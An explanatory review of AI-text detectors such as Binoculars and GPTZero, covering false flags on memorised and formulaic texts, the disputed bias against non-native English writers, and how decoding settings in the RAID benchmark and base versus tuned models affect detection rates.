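| Text | Perplexity | Binoculars score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 2.0 | 0.76 | Machine |
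| "I have a dream" speech | 2.7 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 10.9 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 3.1 | 0.92 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 15.2 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" (unreleased song) | 27.0 | 1.01 | Human |

Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" is nearly as predictable as the speech, but its expected loss is also low, perhaps because the lyrics repeat themselves. Binoculars divides the actual loss by the expected loss, so a low expected loss raises the score. Hans and colleagues describe the song as confidently human, which overstates the result, since its score is only 0.02 above the threshold. The *Cosmos* passage is odd because its perplexity of 11 gives no sign of heavy memorisation.

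The ratio should handle templates better than memorised text. Suppose both of the detector's models give the most likely next token a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.56. A memorised text takes the most likely token every time, so its actual loss is 0.11 and its ratio is about 0.2. A templated text is also very predictable, but if it departs from the most likely token a tenth of the time, as the models predict, its actual loss is 0.56 and its ratio is 1.

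Hans and colleagues think that whether flagging the Constitution is a mistake depends on what the detector is used for. In their view, the score measures how likely a similar language model would be to generate a text, and a model is likely to generate a text it has memorised, even if a human wrote it. They consider the flag acceptable or even desirable in plagiarism detection, but undesirable when the aim is to remove machine-written text from a training corpus.

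Flagging a well-known text is reasonable when checking for plagiarism, because a student who hands in the Constitution has copied it. But a journalist whose article appears on thousands of websites could get the same flag on her own work, and it would be false as a claim about who wrote the article. Emi raises a related worry that publishers' text might look machine-written once they license it for training.

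For these texts, even the ideal ratio of machine to human probability depends on whether copying counts as human writing. In the proof by Koike and colleagues, an idealised model gives each text a probability equal to its share of the training documents. If one document in a million is a copy of the Constitution, the model produces the Constitution with a probability of one in a million. People post copies at about the same rate, so the ratio is about 1 if copying counts. If only fresh composition counts, the human probability is practically zero and the ratio is enormous. Whether flagging the Constitution as machine-written is an error therefore depends on what the user means by a human author.

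### Differences between genres

Raw likelihood can do badly on conventional writing such as academic prose. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on more than 100,000 documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, that clients had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. Log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of them as machine-written, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and Binoculars 0.0%. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5, so the 99.8% mostly reflects a badly placed threshold. The clients were also non-native English speakers, so genre may not be the only cause. But the low figure for Binoculars would make sense if its ratio cancels out much of the predictability of conventional prose.

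*DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,000 human texts from each of four specialised collections with machine-written counterparts. The entropies in the table measure how uncertain a scoring model's next-token predictions were, and the machine column averages the results for four generating models. The last column gives the AUROC for separating the human texts from GPT-4o's by log-likelihood. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a bad threshold can't explain these results.

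| Collection | Entropy, human text | Entropy, machine text | AUROC against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research answers | 2.07 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Legal forum questions and answers | 1.72 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Australian laws and court documents | 1.35 | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Hospital notes | 1.24 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The machine texts are about equally predictable in every collection, while the human texts vary widely. On laws and court documents, log-likelihood ranked the human text as more machine-like than GPT-4o's in about two-thirds of pairs. Binoculars did little better there, with an AUROC of 0.38, compared with 0.95 on the legal forum. This may be because the scoring models had memorised some of the laws, which are public and widely copied, but the test doesn't separate the effect of memorisation from that of legal convention.

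The subject of a text matters less than its form, since two of the collections are about law. The generating model matters too. On the same Australian documents, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.94 against DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model. In Wang and colleagues' test with other generators, plain likelihood performed close to chance on biomedical answers, the easiest collection here. Users therefore can't look up a fixed error rate for a genre.

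Trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and compute no perplexity, make similar errors. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, tested one that wrongly flagged 1 of 1,199 local news articles but 339 of 2,000 Wikipedia introductions, or 17%. They attribute this to Wikipedia's even, formal style. Another possible cause is that the human examples in the training data came largely from Reddit and general web pages. *MAGE* (2023) connects such errors to predictability, finding that the human texts its classifier wrongly flagged were concentrated at low perplexity.

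Not every detector mistakes formal human prose for machine writing, however. Pangram and the current GPTZero, both trained classifiers, flagged none of 50 Wikipedia pages and 50 research abstracts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). With only 50 texts of each kind, a true error rate of up to about 6% could still produce that result. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the same two products flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They flagged 15% and 9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but those abstracts may have been written with AI.

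### A list of known documents

A detector could refuse to judge any text on a list of known documents, but the list would have to cover everything the scoring model has memorised, and few developers publish their training data. Listing only famous documents would not be enough. The blogger veryfineprint reports in *Scanning for Pangram errors* that ZeroGPT flagged the Texas Declaration of Independence as well as the much more famous US one.

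Fame is also a poor guide to what a model has memorised. Prashanth and colleagues found that Pythia could complete some passages that appeared fewer than six times in its training data and followed no simple pattern. These made up 4.5% of the memorised passages in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 11.3% in the largest (12 billion). As scoring models grow, the list would need increasingly obscure entries.

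Testing which texts the scoring model was trained on is also not a reliable way to build the list of exempt texts. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) used GPT-Neo's loss to compare Wikipedia passages from that model's training data with new text by Llama 3.1. In about 80% of pairs, the Llama text looked more like training data than the Wikipedia passage did. A list built this way would exempt machine-written text that the detector is supposed to catch.

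### A separate threshold for each genre

A threshold set on human texts from the right genre controls false accusations. In a study of Kazakh, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), likelihood-based detectors were set to flag 1% of one sample of human passages. They then flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human passages from the same collection, but they also missed much of the machine text. Genre differences also seem regular enough to correct for. Across five kinds of Chinese text in *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), detectors that need no training did poorly on the same kinds whether a machine had written all of the text or only part of it.

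But the detector has to know the genre first, and the text a teacher pastes in doesn't come with a genre label. A single lab report may combine a formulaic methods section with a freely written discussion. Someone also has to collect enough human writing in each genre. *CrisisFake* (2026) used 6,000 separate texts to set thresholds just for social media posts about disasters.

Using a detection threshold chosen on other texts is risky. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set eight detectors to flag at most 5% of the human texts in one benchmark. With the same thresholds, they flagged between 3.9% and 30.2% of the human texts in another benchmark, depending on the detector.

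No threshold can fix a score that ranks texts badly. When Chen and colleagues limited log-likelihood to flagging one human text in a thousand among the Australian laws and court documents, it caught only one in a thousand of GPT-4o's texts.

### A scoring model older than the text

Using a scoring model older than the text avoids the problem of memorisation, except for any older passages the text quotes. A model whose training ended in 2019, for example, can't have memorised an article from 2024. To avoid the problem for the Declaration, someone would have to train a model on data that contains no copies of it or quotations from it.

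Most texts would become only slightly more predictable by being in the training data, because a document that appears there only a few times isn't memorised the way the Declaration is. Naseh and Mireshghallah compared human-written Wikipedia passages from inside and outside GPT-Neo's training data. The training passage had the lower loss in only 66% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This result also weakens Emi's claim that detectors often flag Wikipedia because models train on it. The encyclopaedic style may matter at least as much.

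An old scoring model can't help with templates, because their conventions are older than the model. Leases used the phrase "The Tenant shall pay" long before 2019, so the wording of a lease signed in 2026 would be almost as predictable to a model from 2019 as to a current one. A smaller scoring model wouldn't help much either. Prashanth and colleagues found that their smallest model could continue patterns of repetition and counting almost as well as a model over 150 times its size.

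## The TOEFL essays: are non-native writers flagged more often?

People writing in a second language tend to know fewer words and to rely on phrases they are sure of, so a detector that looks for low perplexity may wrongly flag their writing more often than native speakers' writing. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) reported such a gap in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, about four months after ChatGPT appeared. People still cite their headline figure, a 61% false positive rate for non-native writers, in most arguments about whether schools should use detectors.

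### Seven detectors and 179 essays

The Stanford team collected 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum. All dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The team compared these with 88 essays by US eighth-graders, who are mostly 13 or 14, from a public collection for research on automatic marking. The seven detectors were Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output.

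On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the US ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 (20%) were flagged by all seven detectors and only two were flagged by none. Al Ali and colleagues note in their later study of the same essays that even the best of the seven flagged 48%.

All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, far more than chance would produce. If each detector had flagged 61% of the essays independently, all seven would have flagged about 3% of them, or three essays. The detectors must have been responding to something the 18 essays had in common. Liang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and found that these essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. But most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven unrelated tools would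 be.

### Changing the vocabulary

To test whether limited vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. They also asked it to simplify the US essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. The table shows the average share of essays that the seven detectors flagged.

| Essays | Original | After ChatGPT changed the words | Change in perplexity |
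|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched | 61.22% | 11.77% | Rose |
| US eighth grade, vocabulary simplified | 5.19% | 56.65% | Fell |

Here each essay is compared with another version of itself, so the topic, the argument and the original author stay the same, whereas two groups of writers may differ in ways that nobody measured. Perplexity and the flags moved in opposite directions both times, as expected if the detectors flag text for low perplexity.

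The enriched TOEFL essays are more convincing evidence than the simplified US essays. ChatGPT had rewritten the US essays, so a detector that flagged them may have recognised ChatGPT's wording. ChatGPT's involvement should also have made the TOEFL essays look more machine-written, yet the flags fell by four-fifths, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. A student could therefore have avoided a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise the essay. A similar request for literary language cut the highest detection rate from 100% to 13% on college application essays that ChatGPT had written from scratch.

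The experiment doesn't completely isolate perplexity. Changing an essay's words also changes other features a classifier might have learned to detect, such as how often certain common words appear, and at least one of the seven detectors was a classifier. Low perplexity is the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, but it may not explain every detector's results.

Liang and colleagues also looked for the same effect in professional writing, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' ratings. But it was only just significant (p = 0.035). With so many papers, that p-value implies a gap of about a tenth of the spread between individual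 abstracts, which is too small to produce anything like a difference between 61% and 5%.

### What else separated the two groups

The sample is small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, but sampling error can't explain the result. The gap between the groups was 56 percentage points, and the margin of error for a single detector that flags 61% of 91 essays is about 10 points.

The choice of groups is a bigger problem. All the TOEFL essays came from one Chinese website, so they are weak evidence about speakers of other languages, such as Spanish or Arabic. The writers were preparing for an exam in which candidates often use memorised openings and transitions, which make prose more predictable whatever the writer's first language. The US writers were younger and answered different questions. The study included no TOEFL essays by native English speakers, so its data can't separate the effect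 of writing in a second language from the effect of the exam.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, makes this point more generally. If tightly regulated writing looks more machine-like, part of a group's higher false positive rate may come from the conditions under which its members usually write. Researchers looking for unfairness usually examine attributes of the writer instead, such as first language or dialect.

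### Spelling mistakes and small vocabularies

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and got the opposite result. They compared 450 essays by foreign learners who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays by native schoolchildren, matched by length. They scored the essays with a small Llama base model, skipping each text's first 50 tokens, where the model has little context to predict from. The score, which they call entropy, is the average loss per token.

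| Writers | Number of essays | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, foreign learners | 450 | 3.48 | 32 |
| Czech, native schoolchildren | 450 | 3.19 | 24 |
| Czech, proficient foreign learners | 29 | 2.97 | 19 |
| Czech, native pupils aged 16–18 | 29 | 2.85 | 17 |
| English, TOEFL essays | 91 | 2.50 | 12 |
| English, US eighth-graders | 88 | 2.99 | 20 |

The learners' Czech was less predictable than the native children's, so a detector based on perplexity would have been less likely to flag the learners. The difference between the two large Czech groups is far larger than chance would explain, but the difference between the two small groups is not significant. The last two rows show the essays from the 2023 study. Scoring them with the same model confirmed that the TOEFL essays were more predictable.

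Al Ali and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at single tokens. A long word usually takes up several tokens, and a model can predict the rest from the first. A misspelling makes the later tokens improbable too. Learners' mistakes therefore raise the loss, while their small vocabulary lowers it. The following sentences show both effects with invented loss values.

| Sentence | Tokens | Total loss | Perplexity |
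|---|---|---|---|
| The food was very delicious | 6 | 9.6 | 5 |
| The food was very delishous | 7 | 18.0 | 13 |
| The broth was faintly smoky | 5 | 18.0 | 37 |

The first sentence is correct but plain, and every word is easy to predict. In "delicious", the first token, "del", has a loss of 2.0 and the second, "icious", only 0.1. In "delishous", the tokens "ish" and "ous" that follow "del" have losses of 6.0 and 2.5, and this one misspelling raises the perplexity of the whole sentence from 5 to 13. The third sentence has high perplexity because of its vocabulary. A detector that uses only the score can't distinguish a writer who spells badly from one who chooses unusual words.

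Al Ali and colleagues think mistakes outweigh vocabulary in Czech because its many word endings give learners more chances to go wrong, whereas vocabulary matters more in English. That is plausible, but proficiency could also explain some of the difference. They describe the 450 learner essays as full of errors, and the average loss fell from 3.48 to 2.97 among the proficient learners. English essays with as many mistakes might also have looked more human than a native speaker's.

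The Czech figures also suggest that age matters a lot. The average loss was 0.34 lower for native pupils aged 16 to 18 than for the wider group of native schoolchildren, some of whom were in fifth grade. The gap between the TOEFL essays and the US ones was 0.49. If age has a similar effect in English, much of the gap that Liang and colleagues found could come from comparing candidates for a university-level exam with 13-year-olds, who make more mistakes. The older Czech group had only 29 essays, so the comparison is rough.

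Professional editing allows a cleaner test because it changes the language but not the author or the subject. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts by non-native researchers and applicants before and after native-speaking editors corrected them. The editing company forbade its editors to use AI for rewriting. In documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Binoculars' false positive rate stayed at or near zero.

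Better English therefore made Fast-DetectGPT's errors more frequent, although it had reduced the number of TOEFL essays wrongly flagged. This is probably because the two sets of texts were improved in different ways. ChatGPT was told to use more impressive words in the essays, while the human editors mostly corrected and smoothed the manuscripts. Their edits hardly changed the variety of words, with the ratio of distinct words to total words going from 0.407 to 0.412. Removing mistakes makes a text more predictable, and Park and colleagues suggest that this is why the scores of most likelihood-based detectors rose.

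### Larger and better-matched tests

Yang Jiang and three co-authors at ETS, the organisation that runs the TOEFL, built their own detectors for the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate study. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (*Computers & Education*, 2024), they report accuracy close to 100% and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The detectors used linguistic features from ETS's essay-marking software and perplexity under GPT-2.

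So a detector that used perplexity as one of its inputs treated both groups alike. It differed from the 2023 tools in its training. ETS has a fixed set of questions and many genuine answers from native and non-native candidates, so its detectors could learn what ordinary human answers to those questions look like. A teacher who pastes homework into a website has no such advantage. The GRE result therefore shows that an unbiased detector is possible under exam conditions, but not that any product on sale is unbiased.

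Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where people learning English ask for help with their academic writing. The detector correctly labelled 99.67% of the essays as human, and correcting their grammar did not change the figure. It falsely flagged about one essay in 300, a low rate but well above the 0.01% that Hans and colleagues aimed for on their main benchmarks. Its ratio may cancel out the predictability of simple prose, as it seems to do for academic prose, which would explain why it did so much better than the tools of 2023. But the test included no native writers, so it can't show whether Binoculars flags non-native writers more often.

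*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reports a result that seems even more favourable to Binoculars but needs careful reading. The study used texts by Asian learners of English and a small group of native speakers, all on the same two topics, part-time jobs and a smoking ban in restaurants. Li and Wan found that a writer's proficiency affected the accuracy of all ten detectors they analysed. After adjustment for other attributes, Binoculars was right about 95% of the time for learners of English as a foreign language and 90% for native speakers.

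These percentages measure accuracy on human and machine texts together, so they are not false positive rates. For every human essay, Li and Wan added 12 texts by language models told to imitate a writer of the same background, so about 92% of the texts were machine-written. The result mainly shows that Binoculars was less accurate on machine texts imitating native speakers than on those imitating learners. Only 73 of the 2,569 human writers were native speakers.

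*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison in English. Stowe and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12, 10,664 of them by English-language learners. Learners and native speakers attended the same school system and wrote the same kind of essay, which removes the worst mismatch in the 2023 study. The statistical model also controlled for each essay's perplexity and length, so any effect of being a learner was in addition to the effects of those two.

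Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, but the effects were usually small. Learner status was statistically significant and accounted for more than 5% of what the model could explain for only four detectors. Two of those four, Zippy and one version of DeTeCtive, had AUROCs below 0.5 on a benchmark of similar essays, so they were no use as detectors. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 with an AUROC of 0.994, gave the two groups almost identical average scores. Binoculars was very slightly biased against learners, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT was very slightly biased in their favour.

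Stowe and colleagues also found that the detectors were more likely to flag essays by non-White learners than those by White learners. But most systems were less likely to flag essays by poorer pupils than those by others. The detectors evidently don't penalise every disadvantaged group alike, so a school that checked for bias on only one attribute could miss bias on another.

### A gap that perplexity does not explain

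Al Ali and colleagues also ran the original English essays through Plagramme, a commercial multilingual detector. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the 88 US essays. That rate is much better than the 61% average of 2023, but a university still could not defend a 23-point gap between the two groups. On Czech essays, Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of a sample of 100 by learners and 1% of a sample by native children, a difference too small to be meaningful.

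The correlation between the English essays' loss and Plagramme's scores was between 0 and 0.04. If low perplexity were still the cause of high scores, the correlation would be negative, because the most predictable essays would score highest. There are too few essays to rule out a weak correlation, but enough to rule out a strong one.

Even in 2023, perplexity may not fully explain why detectors flagged so many TOEFL essays. If each group's average losses follow a bell curve with the mean and spread that Al Ali and colleagues measured, a threshold that flags 5% of the US essays would flag just over a quarter of the TOEFL essays. That would be a serious bias, but it is less than half of the 61% that Liang and colleagues observed. The detectors of 2023 mostly used GPT-2, which may have separated the two groups more sharply than the newer scoring model does. If it didn't, other features of the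 essays must also have affected the detectors' results.

A detector can make such errors without measuring perplexity at all. Al Ali and colleagues trained two classifiers, one that used only word frequencies and one that was a Czech language model fine-tuned to tell human text from GPT-4o's. Both learned mostly from newspapers and magazines, and both were nearly perfect on new texts of that kind. On thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, the first wrongly flagged 80% and the second 66%, because abstracts look different from the Czech journalism both had learned from. The classifiers' scores correlated only weakly with perplexity, at most 0.2 on average.

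The second classifier also seemed biased against non-native writers at first, flagging 48% of the learners' essays and 28% of the native children's. Al Ali and colleagues traced the 20-point gap to a formatting difference that the error rates alone would not have revealed. The files of the children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, invisible characters that prevent a line break, and the classifier had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of a human author. After ordinary spaces replaced them, the classifier flagged 58% of the children's essays, more than the learners'.

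Other current products do better than Plagramme on the English essays. GPTZero, one of the seven original detectors, announced in November 2026 that its latest version flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays. The company also reports no false positives among 914 essays by English-language learners in US schools, which it had kept out of its training data. It doesn't say whether it also kept out the TOEFL essays, which have been public since 2023, so the 914 are better evidence. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%. Because all these essays were written by humans, they don't measure how much machine text the same settings would catch.

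GPTZero's announcement also quotes its competitors' figures for texts of at least 300 words. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, reported in October 2023 that it wrongly flagged 1.4% of non-native texts and 1.3% of native ones, and Pangram reports rates close to zero for both groups. Each company tested its own product. If Turnitin's figures are right, not every detector had the bias, even in the year of the Stanford study.

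Even a detector that wrongly flags native and non-native writers equally often can produce many false accusations. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do's August 2026 post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, recounts how Vanderbilt University applied Turnitin's stated error rate of 1% to the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year. The university estimated that about 750 papers would have been falsely flagged, and it switched the detector off.

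### How far the 61% still applies

Do's post begins with the 61% figure and concludes that false positives are worst for students who learned English later. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), a review of research on medical students by Ndacyayisenga, Kidega and Can, gives the false positive rate for non-native writers as 50.2% to 61.3% and credits six experimental studies. But the review's summary table lists only one experiment that compared detectors on native and non-native essays, and the upper figure matches the Stanford average. Repeating the figure in this way makes a single test of 91 essays look like a settled finding about detectors in general.

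The Stanford result holds for the seven detectors as they were in March 2023. Nobody has found an error in it, and Plagramme's failure on the same essays makes it more credible. But it is not a general rule about second-language writers, because the perplexity gap was reversed in Czech and the size of the bias in English depends heavily on the tool. A university that wants to know whether its detector is unfair has to test that detector on its own students' writing.

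Plagramme's 21 false flags remain unexplained. The essays may share stock exam phrases that the detector has learned to associate with chatbots, or the detector may be reacting to some trait of learners' English that perplexity doesn't capture. The collection that Li and Wan used could help decide between these explanations, because its learners and native speakers answered the same questions. If Plagramme flagged only the learners' answers in that collection, the exam could not explain the flags.

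## Sampling temperature and the RAID benchmark

With the same model and prompt, changing the decoding method (the rule for choosing each token from the model's predictions) can change a text's perplexity as much as a human writer's vocabulary can. RAID, released in 2024, was the first large benchmark to vary the decoding method systematically, and several detectors that had looked nearly perfect failed on some of its settings.

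### How the settings change the probabilities

A model first computes a raw score x for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling temperature, written T, divides these scores before they become probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

This is the same as raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The limit is greedy decoding, which always picks that token.

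Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the formula squares them to give 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.54, gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A detector that scores the text with the unscaled model still assigns the tokens losses of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. The average loss is 0.91 × 0.36 + 0.07 × 1.61 + 0.02 × 2.30 = 0.49, and the perplexity is 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for other settings.

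| Setting | Probabilities used for the draw | Perplexity under the unscaled model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 1.9 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.2 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 0.31, 0.46, 0.23 | 4.0 |

With p at 0.8, top-p sampling keeps two tokens, because the first alone falls short of 0.8, and the third becomes impossible.

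A repetition penalty makes tokens the model has already written less likely to recur, usually by dividing their raw scores by a fixed factor. The last row assumes that the top token has a raw score of 10 and is the only one of the three to have appeared before. A factor of 1.2 then cuts its probability by more than half. Every text has to repeat words such as "the" and "of", so the penalty repeatedly steers the model away from the most likely token.

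A three-token example understates the effect of a high temperature, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of unlikely tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 increases the tail's combined share from 10% to 28%, and a temperature of 1.3 increases it to 72%. Each unlikely token that is sampled then becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

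### Detection rates in RAID

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) started from 14,971 human-written texts in eight genres: scientific abstracts, book summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. It gave each text's title to 11 models and asked for a matching text. The models included GPT-2, GPT-4, Llama 2 and both the base and assistant versions of Mistral and MPT, two open models. For each title, every model wrote one text with greedy decoding and one with plain sampling at a temperature of 1, and every open model wrote two more with a repetition penalty of 1.2.

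This produced 509,014 machine texts. Adding altered copies, such as ones with misspellings or swapped synonyms, brought the collection to about 6.2 million. The team then ran 12 detectors, with thresholds set to flag 5% of human texts. The table shows the detection rates for unaltered texts written by the open models. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are likelihood-based, while RADAR and GPTZero are trained classifiers. Originality.ai is a commercial product.

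| Detector | Assistant, greedy | Assistant, sampling | Assistant, sampling with penalty | Base, greedy | Base, sampling | Base, sampling with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.9% | 99.7% | 60.6% | 99.9% | 72.4% | 0.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 98.6% | 96.2% | 40.5% | 97.8% | 79.7% | 0.6% |
| RADAR | 88.8% | 85.6% | 66.4% | 91.8% | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| GPTZero | 98.8% | 98.4% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
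| Originality.ai | 98.6% | 97.7% | 72.5% | 99.9% | 89.0% | 51.2% |

On text sampled from base models with a repetition penalty, Binoculars detected only 0.6% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%. This is worse than guessing, since it was about eight times as likely to flag a human text as a machine one. The penalty reduced the trained classifiers' detection rates less on assistant text, but GPTZero missed most base-model text even without the penalty.

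These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and GPTZero and Originality.ai have changed their detectors since Dugan and colleagues ran them in January 2024. The benchmark is still in use, however. Binoculars caught 79.6% of the unaltered machine texts overall in the original test. La Cava and Tagarelli found a much higher rate in 2026, but they did not separate the decoding settings.

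### Later tests with more settings

In 2025, Dubois and colleagues made a finer comparison, using 37 decoding settings on one small base model, Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the detectors an advantage by scoring the texts with the same model and its assistant version. Human texts had an average perplexity of 14.

| Setting | Perplexity of the machine text | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
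| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

Binoculars fails on text sampled at temperatures above 1 because it averages its expected loss over the base model's unscaled predictions, which in effect assumes a temperature of 1. In the three-token example, if both of its models gave the same probabilities, the expected loss would be 0.80. The ratio of actual to expected loss would be 0.61 at a temperature of 0.5, 1.0 at a temperature of 1 and 1.36 at a temperature of 2. Low ratios indicate machine text, so text sampled at the highest temperature looks the most human. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts a similar expected value and has the same problem.

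An AUROC near zero means the ranking is inverted, so a second threshold that flags suspiciously high scores would catch much of this text, as Dubois and colleagues point out. But it would also risk flagging human writers who use unusual vocabulary or make many spelling mistakes. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) confirms the general pattern for temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4. Every method it tested got worse as the sampling became broader, and above 1.2 the ranking could reverse.

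A classifier can learn to handle different sampling settings if its training data includes them. When Dubois and colleagues trained one only on text generated at temperatures below 1, its accuracy on text generated at temperatures above 1 was 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised its accuracy to at least 95% on each.

However, replacing the human test texts with news articles from another source cut the average accuracy to 72%, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise its particular human examples. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Human texts in benchmarks often keep formatting from their sources, while machine texts are clean blocks. The non-breaking spaces in the Czech essays caused a similar problem.

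### Why assistants write predictable text

In RAID, switching from greedy decoding to sampling barely affected how well Binoculars detected text from assistants, but cut its detection rate for base models from 99.9% to 72.4%. The difference comes from instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. A base model has learned to continue text by millions of authors, so it spreads its probability over many continuations. Instruction tuning rewards the model for answering in a helpful, polished way, which concentrates the probability on far fewer phrasings.

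*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of choices the model has at each step. It is the exponential of the model's average entropy as it writes. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

Temperature also has less effect on perplexity when the distribution is narrow. If the three tokens had probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 would increase the perplexity only from 1.03 to 1.17. With the original probabilities, it rose from 1.6 to 2.2. In general, the derivative of the average loss at one position with respect to 1/T is minus the variance of the tokens' log-probabilities under the scaled distribution, which is small when one token is almost certain.

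These predictable phrasings may already be present in the base model before tuning. Yang and colleagues found that a base model's branching factor also fell quickly when they started its answer with a few words in an assistant's style. They suggest that tuning mostly steers the model towards openings such as "Sure", which the base model already continued in predictable ways.

The effect also appears when a different model scores the texts. Under an early Llama model, RAID's human texts had an average perplexity of 9.1. Texts from Mistral's base version averaged 7.7 and those from its assistant version 4.3, while the corresponding averages for MPT were 14.0 and 7.1. Text from MPT's base version was, on average, less predictable than the human text, although these averages mix all four decoding settings.

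Default settings make machine text more predictable still. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran 5,261 human texts through five open models to measure how often people used tokens that common settings rule out. Keeping only the 10 most likely tokens would have excluded about 18% of the tokens the writers chose. Keeping 50, or using top-p sampling at 0.9, would have excluded about 8%. At that rate, a 200-token human passage contains around 16 tokens that the model could not have produced at those points. In a separate check with GPT-2 models, the 10-token cut-off excluded 42% of tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12% of those in function words.

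This gap is enough for a very simple detector to work. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained classifiers on two numbers, a text's average log-probability and the variety of its word sequences. When each classifier learned from one model at one setting, the average AUROC was about 0.97 across 1.86 million machine texts. A classifier trained only on GPT-2's texts still reached 0.949 on newer open models. This suggests that different models share a signal that comes partly from how people run them.

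### Does base-model text pass as human?

If detectors respond mainly to tuning, text from an untuned model should escape detection. Xu, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) with two commercial trained classifiers, GPTZero and Pangram. They gave models the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages and ran the detectors only on the continuations. The table shows the average probability that each detector assigned to a human author.

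| Model that wrote the continuation | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

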